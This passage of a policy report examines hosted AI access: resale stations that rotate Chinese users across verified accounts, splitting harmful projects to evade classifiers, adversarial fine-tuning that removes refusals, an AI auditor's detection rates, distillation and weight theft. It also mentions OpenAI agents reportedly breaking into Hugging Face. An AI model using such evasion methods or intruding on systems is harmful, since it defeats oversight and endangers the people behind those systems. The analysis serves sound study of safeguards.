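The resale trade doesn't depend on any one station. When a ban hits one station's accounts, the merchants who supplied them still have others to sell, and customers can move to another station or wait for the first to restock, which Qian says can take only hours. The software is easy to find, and 11 of the 17 services in the CISPA study used open-source programs built for pooling and reselling access. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. Stations come and go anyway. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing, and the study doesn't link the closures to enforcement.

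The Chinese government could act against the operators more easily than an American company can. AI services that haven't registered and passed a security assessment are illegal in China, so most stations break Chinese rules as well as Anthropic's. But Qian finds that the government isn't especially motivated to keep Chinese developers away from American models. Small stations mostly escape punishment, though the risk is greater for bigger ones.

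### What the host loses

A host uses identity to attribute requests to someone, connect related accounts and shut users out. Suppose a station that resells access has 1,000 customers who each send 200 requests a month. If it spreads those requests evenly over 50 accounts, each account sends 4,000 a month. If one customer is writing missile software, each account sends four requests for that software and 3,996 for other customers.

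Attribution is the first thing to fail when accounts are resold. The host can name the account and perhaps the person who took the selfie, but that person may have sold the account and never used the model. DoNews' *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026), a second copy of the commentary on Huxiu, describes the same effect at OpenAI, which sees a single caller when many people share one key. Evidence about the real customer still exists elsewhere, since the station can keep the requests and WeChat or Alipay has a record of the payment. Chinese investigators could plausibly obtain both, and would then know more than the American host about who had used its model.

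Linking related accounts becomes harder in two ways. The 50 accounts may share a server and look like one organisation, although 1,000 unrelated people use them, and the missile project looks like 50 small fragments. Qian expects tools such as Anthropic's Clio to keep finding spam, because spam requests look alike, but to struggle with a harmful project that someone has deliberately split into innocent-looking pieces.

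A host can still use text to link accounts when their owners' details do not connect them. For example, the Russian drone group's repeated coordinate could have linked its accounts. But the host has to look for such a detail before it deletes the unflagged text.

Resale weakens suspension more than it weakens other controls. If the provider closes one of the station's 50 accounts, the station loses 2% of its capacity, and the missile customer may not notice. Closing all 50 stops the missile work and cuts off 999 other people, but only until the station buys new accounts.

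### What the host keeps

Some safeguards don't depend on knowing who the customer is, so they still apply when access is resold. The classifiers screen the text of a request whoever sent it, and the model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also has a larger model review riskier conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the larger model can withhold an answer, according to Fortune (2026). When the CISPA team tried several jailbreaks through the proxies, the answers were sometimes more harmful than the official ones and sometimes less harmful, with no consistent sign that resale weakens a model's refusals.

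The host can usually still judge a conversation as a whole, because software normally sends the earlier conversation along with each new request, even if the station has switched accounts. Switching also costs the station money. Hosts charge much less for context they have recently processed, and Qian notes that stations lose this discount when they rotate accounts.

Meduza reports that Anthropic's usage policy has specified since 12 November that customers may not use Claude to build guidance and control software for weapons. A request that mentions a warhead is easy to judge under that rule. To judge an ambiguous request, such as one for camera-tracking code, the host also needs to know who the customer is, and it loses that information when an account is resold.

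### How the hosts have responded

Anthropic has mostly tried to find and close accounts. After the July reports, it said it was expanding its detection systems and shutting down accounts that broke the rules. EconoTimes reports that signs of unauthorised resale can now trigger an identity check. This makes sense because a resale station's traffic may look odd even when each request looks ordinary. For example, few individuals work on 20 unrelated programming projects around the clock.

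Since 20 November, intermediaries that give other people direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) explains that an app which only uses a model for its own features does not need it. Approved services must maintain safeguards that match OpenAI's and investigate suspected violations. According to Huxiu, they must also enforce each other's bans, so that a user banned from one service can't join another.

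OpenAI also lets intermediaries attach a safety identifier to each request, a label that distinguishes one end user from another without revealing a name. In the example above, the missile customer's 200 requests would carry the same label across all 50 accounts, so OpenAI could read them together and block only that customer. This would restore much of the oversight that OpenAI loses through resale, if the intermediary assigns the labels honestly. An unregistered station has no reason to apply for approval or label its customers.

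Neither company has published figures on whether its measures work. The resale price would be a useful indicator, since it should rise towards the official price as accounts become harder to get and keep. The prices Huxiu gave in October were still close to those Qian had found in May. That same month IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relayed a report that the trade had expanded rapidly. OpenAI's approval rule is too recent to have shown an effect.

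People now sell verified accounts. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, describes advertisements for Claude accounts in the names of Indonesians, priced at 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $340) depending on the subscription. The sellers did not promise that the accounts would survive later checks, which suggests that enforcement causes them some trouble. Antipov also relays a viral post by a man who said he rode a motorcycle 1,500 kilometres from Bali to Sumatra, offering villagers cash to complete identity checks. Nobody has independently confirmed his story.

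Better detection of fakes would solve only part of the problem, as Persona's own statistics show. Antipov reports that in the first half of 2026 Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that companies in various industries had rejected as fraudulent, and that 76.5% of the attempts involved no AI-generated images. These figures cover only the frauds that Persona caught. When a villager holds up a genuine identity card and takes a genuine selfie, there is no fake for the software to detect.

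A foreign inspector would face the same difficulty with less information. For each resold account, the host's file could contain a real passport, a matching face, a permitted country and a valid card. The inspector could not tell from the file whether the host had been deceived or had chosen not to investigate.

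## Fine-tuning through a hosted interface

The safeguards described so far protect a model whose weights only the host can change. Some hosts also sell a fine-tuning endpoint, a service that trains a model further on a customer's examples without handing over the weights. An army could get a specialised model this way, and the training can weaken the refusals the developer built in.

### How a tuning job works

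Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes the usual steps. The customer chooses a base model, uploads a file of examples and starts the job. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the customer wants, and Google recommends at least 100 to 500 examples. Google's computers then adjust the model to make similar answers more likely. When they finish, the customer gets an address where its software can send requests to the new variant.

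Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a similar service, with jobs that take minutes to hours. In its sample file, a chatbot called Clippy answers general-knowledge questions correctly but sarcastically. Customers can also supply pairs of answers marked as better and worse or, in reinforcement fine-tuning, a grader that scores the model's attempts. For models served through Microsoft's API, only the customer can use the tuned variant, but the customer can't download it.

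Hosts can do this cheaply because they don't need to retrain the whole model. Microsoft uses a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W unchanged and learns a correction BA, the product of two much smaller matrices, so the variant uses W + BA. If W is 10,000 by 10,000, it holds 100 million numbers. If B is 10,000 by 16 and A is 16 by 10,000, together they hold only 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many. A host can therefore keep one copy of a base model and many small corrections for different customers.

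### What the training changes

Ordinary use does not change a model's weights, so however a customer phrases a request, the next conversation starts from the same model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and with them the model's behaviour in every later conversation, including its refusals, which also depend on the weights. The host's classifiers and account checks run outside the model, so they stay in place.

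Researchers have removed models' safeguards through commercial fine-tuning endpoints, as Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) recount in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*. Davies, Winsor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) found in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs* that any defence that judges training examples or requests one at a time has fundamental limits.

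Harmless training data sometimes weakens the safeguards too, so a host that finds a weakened variant can't conclude that the customer meant to produce it.

### Checking the data and the finished model

A host can screen training data before fine-tuning a model. Microsoft does this automatically, and the job fails if the scan finds harmful content above a set severity. The customer then gets a message naming the categories found, such as violence or self-harm. This helps an honest customer clean up the file, but it is just as useful to someone trying to get harmful data past the scan.

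Software has to do most of this reading. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* gives a limit of 10 million text examples per dataset. At five seconds per example, a person would need almost 14,000 hours to read a dataset of that size.

Filters for harmful content are also a poor way to find weapons work. They could flag examples written for an army surgeon's assistant, which would mention blood often, and miss examples about keeping a moving object in a camera's view, which would contain nothing violent.

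The host can then test the variant before anyone uses it. Microsoft checks each finished model for harmful answers before the customer can deploy it. A customer who pauses a job can deploy the partly trained version, but only after safety tests. However, a standard test may miss a change that appears only in the conditions the customer trained for. When Egler and colleagues ran a standard set of harmful prompts on models they had deliberately tuned to misbehave, the models looked relatively safe.

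### An AI auditor

Egler and colleagues therefore tried having an AI agent investigate each tuning job as a whole. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, with no extra training for the task. They gave it the customer's training data, the original model and the tuned model.

The agent could read individual examples or get a summary of the dataset. It could also prompt both models and compare their answers, write code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful prompts, which it could adapt to what it found in the data. After about 20 steps, it gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

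The team used OpenAI's own endpoint to make 13 tuned versions of OpenAI models, eight adversarial and five benign, and tested the agent on them. The data for the adversarial models had passed ordinary content screening. The agent audited every model 20 times with each set of tools, more than 1,400 audits in total. The team then compared how many adversarial models each set of tools caught at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of benign models.

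| What the agent could use | Adversarial models detected |
|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 1.4% |
| Standard benchmark | 19.4% |
| Training data | 23.1% |
| Training data and questions | 20.3% |
| Training data, questions and an adapted benchmark | 47.7% |
| All tools | 56.2% |

The large gain came from letting the agent adapt its tests. It could read the data, guess what the customer was training the model to do, and test that guess, whereas an agent that could only ask questions had no basis for choosing them.

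The best result was 90 detections in 160 audits of adversarial models, with one false alarm in 100 audits of benign ones. One false alarm is too few to estimate the error rate precisely. The true rate could easily be as high as 5%, and the 100 audits covered only five different models. At a threshold strict enough to remove that false alarm, the detection rate fell to 6.2%.

Combining audits made the method more reliable. In another test, ten agents audited each job separately and a lead agent reviewed their reports. Using only the training data and questions, they detected 49.4% of the adversarial models with no false alarms. A single agent with the same tools detected 5.6%, also with no false alarms.

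Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. One benign model, tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little available training data, occasionally answered harmful questions it should have refused. Nobody intended this, but a host might still want to know before deploying the model.

The researchers acknowledge that attackers can still often evade the agent. Their own attempts to distract it failed, but they think a sophisticated adversary might succeed. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model, and a current one would probably do better, though attackers have better models too.

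Even so, a 1% false-alarm rate is much more useful here than in the screening of ordinary requests, because there are far fewer tuning jobs. Suppose a host runs 10,000 jobs a month, ten of them adversarial. The agent would flag five or six of those and about 100 others, so roughly one flag in 19 would be correct. At an hour per flag, one reviewer could check them all in under three weeks. The agent would miss the other four or five adversarial jobs, and the resulting models would go into service.

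### Monitoring and vetting after the audit

The host can keep monitoring those models while they are in use. Filters that judge one answer at a time have the limits that Davies and colleagues found, but the host can also examine each model's traffic as a whole. Egler and colleagues left this monitoring to later research, so their detection rate doesn't include any additional cases it would catch.

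The training file may be better evidence of purpose than the request logs, because 500 examples of camera-tracking code show what the customer wants the model to do routinely, while one request shows only a single task. But Microsoft lets customers delete their training files and tuned models, so a pledge between states would need a rule on keeping them.

A list of the variants in service would also be incomplete. Microsoft removes a variant from service if it goes unused for more than 15 days, but keeps the tuned model, and the customer can put it back in service at any time. An inspector would have to ask about stored variants as well as running ones.

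Hosts can avoid some of these problems by choosing who may tune a model. On 30 May 2026 Microsoft announced that reinforcement fine-tuning for GPT-5 was generally available but "gated", meaning that customers need approval. For security work, Google does the specialised training itself. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber is an ordinary Gemini model with further training for cybersecurity, available only to approved customers. Google chose the training data, so it doesn't have to work out what a customer intends the training to achieve.

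Vetting works well against criminals and anonymous buyers but badly against a state that wants to break its own promise, because a defence ministry is one of the easiest customers to identify. A host that reserved fine-tuning for well-known organisations with a lawful purpose would have little reason to turn away its own country's armed forces.

### Which models customers can tune in late 2026

Fine-tuning matters less to a pledge about the strongest models if customers can't tune them. In *Part 2*, an essay in a machine-learning newsletter, Toppin (2026) called fine-tuning "effectively dead" on proprietary frontier models, with Google as the exception. The hosts' documentation largely supports this, although the service hasn't disappeared entirely.

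| Developer | Models that customers can tune | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, own service | Apparently GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers only, until 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | Older models and GPT-5 | Approval needed for GPT-5 |
| Anthropic, through Amazon | Claude 3 Haiku | One American cloud region |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | No Gemini 4 model listed |
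| Amazon | Several Nova models, including Nova 2 Lite | Mostly one American cloud region |

OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives the timetable for closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, the company stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July, it extended the restriction to organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models.

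Customers already had few models to choose from. In May a customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* listed only the GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini as available for fine-tuning. OpenAI had announced in April that it would shut down o4-mini and the tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said it will add no new models during the wind-down.

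AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, which dates from March 2024. It also lists Amazon's own Nova models, which Toppin's essay leaves out.

Google is the exception. It made fine-tuning generally available for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Its launch notes for four Gemini 4 models that autumn list many features, but not fine-tuning. Google may add it later, since Gemini 3.8 Flash had been on sale for 11 weeks before customers could tune it. In November 2025, Google's customers could also tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, treated as the company's leading model in a comparison of developers that month.

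Microsoft's list of tunable models is the hardest to establish. In May it included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, but Microsoft later listed the GPT-4.1 models for retirement on 14 October. Microsoft also advertised itself as the only company that would still tune GPT-4o after March. A cloud company can therefore keep tuning a model after the model's developer has stopped, and a pledge that bound only developers would not cover this.

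In an email to developers quoted by Sawers, OpenAI said it was closing its fine-tuning platform because newer models follow instructions better and "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster". Toppin suspects that AI companies want to make it harder for customers to leave. Both reasons are commercial and unrelated to misuse, and the companies could reverse the decision if demand returned.

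A government also doesn't need self-service fine-tuning. OpenAI has offered to have its own researchers help customers build custom models, and any developer could do the same for a defence ministry under contract. Such a project would not appear in the developer's public documentation.

### What a promise between states would have to cover

If a hosted-access pledge between the United States and China named only base models, either side could fine-tune one and argue that the result was a different model. The pledge would therefore have to cover every variant of a listed model, including variants of variants.

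Hosted fine-tuning could produce a very large number of models. Microsoft lets customers fine-tune an already tuned OpenAI model again. Each finished job leaves up to three recent versions, and the customer can deploy any of them or train it further, so ten jobs could leave a customer with 30 usable models. OpenAI has reported that thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models through its fine-tuning endpoint after it opened in August 2023.

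Testing the base model wouldn't show how its variants behave. Even if an inspector could confirm that a data centre was running the declared base model, the small correction that turns it into a variant could still change its answers. The two states would need a register of variants, listing each one's training data and the tests it had passed.

Even with a register, military work would be hard to recognise. A sports-camera company and a maker of interceptor drones could each upload 500 examples of code for following a fast object. The data filter would probably pass both files, and both variants would still refuse to explain how to make a bomb. EdgeRunner's records drawn from military documents would be easier to recognise, but training a model on army manuals is lawful, and a pledge might well permit it.

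The auditing agent would not help much here. Its instructions were to consider whether the tuned model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to be dangerous, and whether bad behaviour spreads to other subjects. They did not cover who would use the model or for what. A well-behaved military model should therefore get a low risk score, even if the host had promised not to build one.

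A foreign inspector would probably also have less information than the agent did. A defence ministry might let the inspector question a variant, but it would be reluctant to hand over training data that could reveal what its forces were preparing for. When Egler and colleagues limited their agent to asking questions, it detected 1.4% of the adversarial models.

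## How a model's abilities can leave the host

A model tuned through a hosted endpoint stays on the host's computers, but its abilities can still leave. A rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a thief can copy the weights, or the developer can publish them. After any of these, someone has a capable model that no host can switch off and whose use no host screens or logs.

### How answers become training data

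Distillation means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Someone copying a rival's model writes many prompts about one skill, such as repairing software, and sends them to the teacher. They then discard the bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests, and train the student to reproduce the rest.

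At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training raises the probability of the word the teacher used. The usual measure of error is the sum of −log p over all the words, where p is the probability the student gave the teacher's word. A word given a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the sum, while one given a 90% chance adds only 0.1, so training concentrates on the places where the two models differ. Over millions of answers, the student picks up the teacher's methods and can apply them to new problems.

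Copiers also use the teacher in less direct ways. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria. A developer can use such grades in reinforcement learning, where a model tries a task, receives a score and adjusts. Other prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, since worked solutions teach a student more than bare results. Copiers can also have the teacher invent tens of thousands of practice tasks.

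The copier saves much of the work of finding good examples, but still needs chips and a capable student model. The student learns only from what the copier asked and the host answered. If the host's classifiers block requests for attack code, the student gets few examples of it.

Training a copy on a hosted model's answers does not transfer the host's classifiers. Anthropic argues that a copy is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because a copier can delete every refusal from the training data.

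### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out more than 16 million exchanges, each a request and Claude's answer.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and answers on political subjects that would satisfy censors |
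| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, use of software tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

The laboratories bought access through resellers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. Anthropic says it identified the laboratories from network addresses and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's copying while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

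The reported numbers then grew. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October study from an American think tank, reports that Anthropic attributed another 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators linked to Alibaba. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* gives a later figure of over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added. At its peak the traffic reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 per account.

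Anthropic could detect all this because the traffic went through its servers. But it can't take back the answers, and the models trained on them now run elsewhere.

The American government made the same accusation in a memo of 23 April. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, wrote that foreign entities "principally based in China" were running deliberate, industrial-scale distillation campaigns. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, he promised to share information with American AI companies, help them coordinate their defences, develop best practices with them and "explore a range of measures" against those responsible. The memo imposed no penalties and named no companies. Defense One (2026) reports that Kratsios also acknowledged that distilled models do not fully match the performance of the originals.

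In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026). Later that month OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

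PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander". Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June allegation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when they reported. They quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said that the whole industry uses distillation and that Anthropic wanted to "kick away the ladder". He is right that the whole industry uses distillation, and Anthropic says so too, but it accuses the laboratories of using false accounts to copy a competitor's model without permission.

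### How much distillation explains

In their September advisory, quoted by CyberScoop, the three American agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic had made the milder claim that the companies' progress depends on distillation "in significant part". Anthropic has the logs, but it also has an interest in this conclusion, because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China, which look less effective if Chinese laboratories are catching up on their own.

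Even some people who favour a hard line find the evidence incomplete. The Just Security article, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't show how much any one laboratory relies on distillation. SCSP likewise notes that test scores can't distinguish Chinese engineering from copied ability.

The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how good the resulting model will be. DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in the February figures, yet CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later judged DeepSeek V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. DeepSeek may have done more distillation than these figures include, because Anthropic counted only the use of Claude that it detected, and OpenAI says DeepSeek also tried to distil its models.

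The volume is also small by the standards of AI training. If each answer contained 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), 16 million answers would come to 16 billion tokens, while developers train large models on trillions. That is too few to replace most of the training, but the answers could still matter a great deal in its last stages, when developers use much smaller sets of chosen examples to teach reasoning and coding.

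ByteDance offers a rough comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If so, a large Chinese developer could manage without distillation, but its founder expected it to advance more slowly. As a description of distillation's role, "an important accelerator" fits the evidence better than "the core" or "slander".

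The dispute matters for hosted access because American hosts can slow Chinese progress more by catching resold accounts if that progress relies heavily on distillation. Better account checks will make little difference if it depends mostly on Chinese engineering.

### Theft of the weights

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model, including the abilities that the host's classifiers keep from customers. The host still has its own copy and may not notice the theft. Suspending accounts wouldn't stop the thief, who doesn't need an account to use the model and can share the weights with others. Even if police recover one stolen copy, they can't know it was the only one.

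The size of a large model's weights makes them somewhat harder to steal. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each. A connection that carries one gigabit per second could move them in under two hours, but one a hundredth as fast would take seven and a half days. Text answers need very little capacity, so a host can slow a theft by limiting how much data leaves the machines that hold the weights. Anthropic described such limits in 2025. They don't stop an insider who can change the limit or carry out a disk, and the weights also have to be protected at every cloud company that serves the model.

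The usual measure of this kind of security is a five-level scale that the research institute RAND proposed in 2024. The first level should stop amateurs, and the third should stop criminal gangs and many insiders. The fifth should stop the most capable states even when the theft is a top priority for them, and RAND expected that reaching that level would take years of further work.

In May 2025 Anthropic announced protections meant to stop most attackers, but not the most sophisticated insiders or state programmes that specifically target the company. Google DeepMind's safety framework that year recommended RAND's second security level for models that could help people build weapons of mass destruction, and higher levels for models that could automate AI research. These are the companies' own descriptions, and they date from when their models were much less valuable to steal. Neither company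 then claimed to be safe from a determined intelligence service, which is the thief that matters most for a pledge between the United States and China.

Such services are certainly interested. Mahmood testified to a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies and state-backed operatives target American AI by means that include espionage and distillation. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58% of targeted state-sponsored attacks on technology companies. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and its figure is a share of attacks, not of stolen models.

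The possibility of theft would also make accusations of cheating harder to settle. American inspectors who found Claude running in a Chinese military data centre would know that the weights had leaked. But if Chinese inspectors found Claude running without logs in an American one, the US government could blame a thief or a rogue contractor, and the inspectors could not tell from the weights who had moved them.

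### Open release and Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 went from a hosted service to open weights within days. Moonshot launched it on 16 July 2026 and scheduled the release of the weights for 27 July. Before the release, Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model.

In those eleven days, British and American government testers examined K3's hacking ability. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the planned release. They found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write attack code or break into simulated networks. The testers could publish that finding but had no say over the release.

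How K3 compares with the American models depends on the task. It beat Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at writing the visible parts of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). SCSP puts K3 at 158 and Fable 5 at 163 on Epoch AI's general index of ability.

K3 did much worse at hacking. One test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while K3 did not in any. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

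The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness at hacking. American hosts block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would see few examples of hacking. Moonshot may also have put less effort into hacking than into coding.

The comparison overstates what ordinary customers would gain from the American models. To measure those models' full ability, the testers switched off the outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. Someone planning a break-in might therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger model that refuses.

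### Measuring the gap

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, from the release of the first hosted model to reach the open model's score to the release of the open model itself. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched a hosted model from February on short hacking tasks and one from November 2025 on longer attacks, a gap of four to seven months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure, from October, for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

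| Tester | Ability | Open-weight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Judging furniture assembly from photographs | Several | About 7 months |
| UK AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | The best at each point | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, earlier in 2026 | General | DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |

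The two general estimates differ by a factor of two, partly because the testers used different sets of tasks. CAISI included two tests whose questions developers could not have seen in advance, which makes it harder for a model to look better than it is. The table supports an estimate of about half a year, with less for general ability and perhaps more for some skills.

The gap in ability can also change while the gap in months stays the same. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to eight points on its index, or two points a month. If hosted models began to improve at four points a month, an open model could still be four months behind but trail by 16 points.

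### What a download leaves behind

A person who downloads K3 receives its weights, but the classifiers, identity checks and logs stay on the host's machines, and the new owner can run the model without replacing them. A developer can publish its filters with the model and make their use a condition of the licence, but a weapons team could leave them off without anyone seeing.

A copy of the weights keeps the model's refusals, but whoever has the copy can train them out. Moonshot also cannot fix a bypass for every K3 user at once, as Anthropic did for Fable 5 with a new classifier. It can only publish a new version and hope people stop using the old one.

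### Whether buying time is enough

Critics of hosted access object that it only buys time. If anyone can download a comparable model within about half a year, restricting the hosted one seems to achieve little, and honest customers have to put up with false alarms. The measurements support the first part of this objection. UK AISI's gap for hacking was six to ten months through most of 2025 and had shrunk by about a third by mid-2026. On Epoch AI's general measure, however, the gap was around three months in October 2025 and four the following May, so open models are following closely but not steadily catching up.

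Defenders of hosting reply that even a delay of months is useful. In April 2026 two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen, which gave governments and companies reason to start repairing their software. Three months later K3, which was better at hacking than the best open model of June, still could not gain full control in any of the 41 browser cases. Anyone who used those three months to find and fix flaws had a head start.

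That head start from finding flaws early with a better hosted model doesn't help much if fixes take weeks to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. A published fix shows attackers where the flaw is, and an open model now makes it cheap to exploit the flaw before the update arrives.

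People also disagree about whether open models help attackers or defenders more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, calls that overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Hugging Face is a technology company with expert staff, so its experience is weak evidence of how well hospitals could defend themselves.

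The case for buying time is weaker for conventional weapons. Protection against guided drones consists largely of jammers, nets and interceptors, which armies have to order, build and deliver rather than install as a software update. Few armies can do that in six months. In Anthropic's drone tests, Claude Opus 5 was far ahead of K3. If open models close that gap as quickly as they have in hacking, they will do so before most armies have the equipment they need.

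How much hosting helps also depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute ability or from its ability relative to other models. If a certain level of ability is enough to build a good guidance system, a six-month delay ends once an open model reaches that level, however far hosted models have advanced by then. In a contest between attackers and defenders, such as finding flaws in software, the side with the better model may keep its advantage as long as the gap lasts, and hosting can renew that gap with each generation of models.

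All of these measurements come from a period when Chinese companies were free to publish strong models. GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 are all Chinese, so a pledge that bound both countries would remove the models that now determine the gap. Distillation, theft and developers in other countries would still narrow it, but probably more slowly. The objection is therefore much stronger against hosting by American companies alone than against a pledge by both states. Beijing may already be reconsidering unrestricted release, since its draft export catalogue points towards stricter rules for some open-weight models than for others.

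## Whether remote access counts as an export: American and Chinese rules

Governments usually keep sensitive technology at home through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Legislators wrote these laws for things that move, such as machine tools, blueprints and computer files. When someone abroad uses a hosted model, the model stays on its server, and only questions and answers cross the border. In 2026 the American and Chinese governments both had to decide whether such remote access is an export, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

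### Export, deemed export and release

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main American rules, the Export Administration Regulations. An export ordinarily means sending or taking a controlled item out of the United States. But a foreign engineer could also study a controlled design in Ohio and take the knowledge home, so the regulations also cover "deemed exports". Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

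Whether remote access counts as an export then depends largely on what "release" means. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release. Potential access is not a release, because it does not reveal the underlying technology.

If an American developer emails a file of controlled weights to a laboratory in Paris, it has exported them. If it gives the file to a French researcher visiting Boston, it has probably made a deemed export. But if the researcher uses the developer's public chatbot, she receives only the model's text output, not the weights.

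Until June 2026, American companies thought they knew how the law treated remote access. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a note from an international law firm, says that companies widely relied on these opinions and that BIS still had them on its website in June 2026.

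The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not change this view. It capped chip exports by country and created a control category for model weights, but it did not cover using a model over a network. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown describes the result as a policy of not enforcing the rule, whereas Harvard Law Review calls it a rescission. In practice, no one was applying a specific export rule to AI weights when Anthropic launched Fable 5.

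### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

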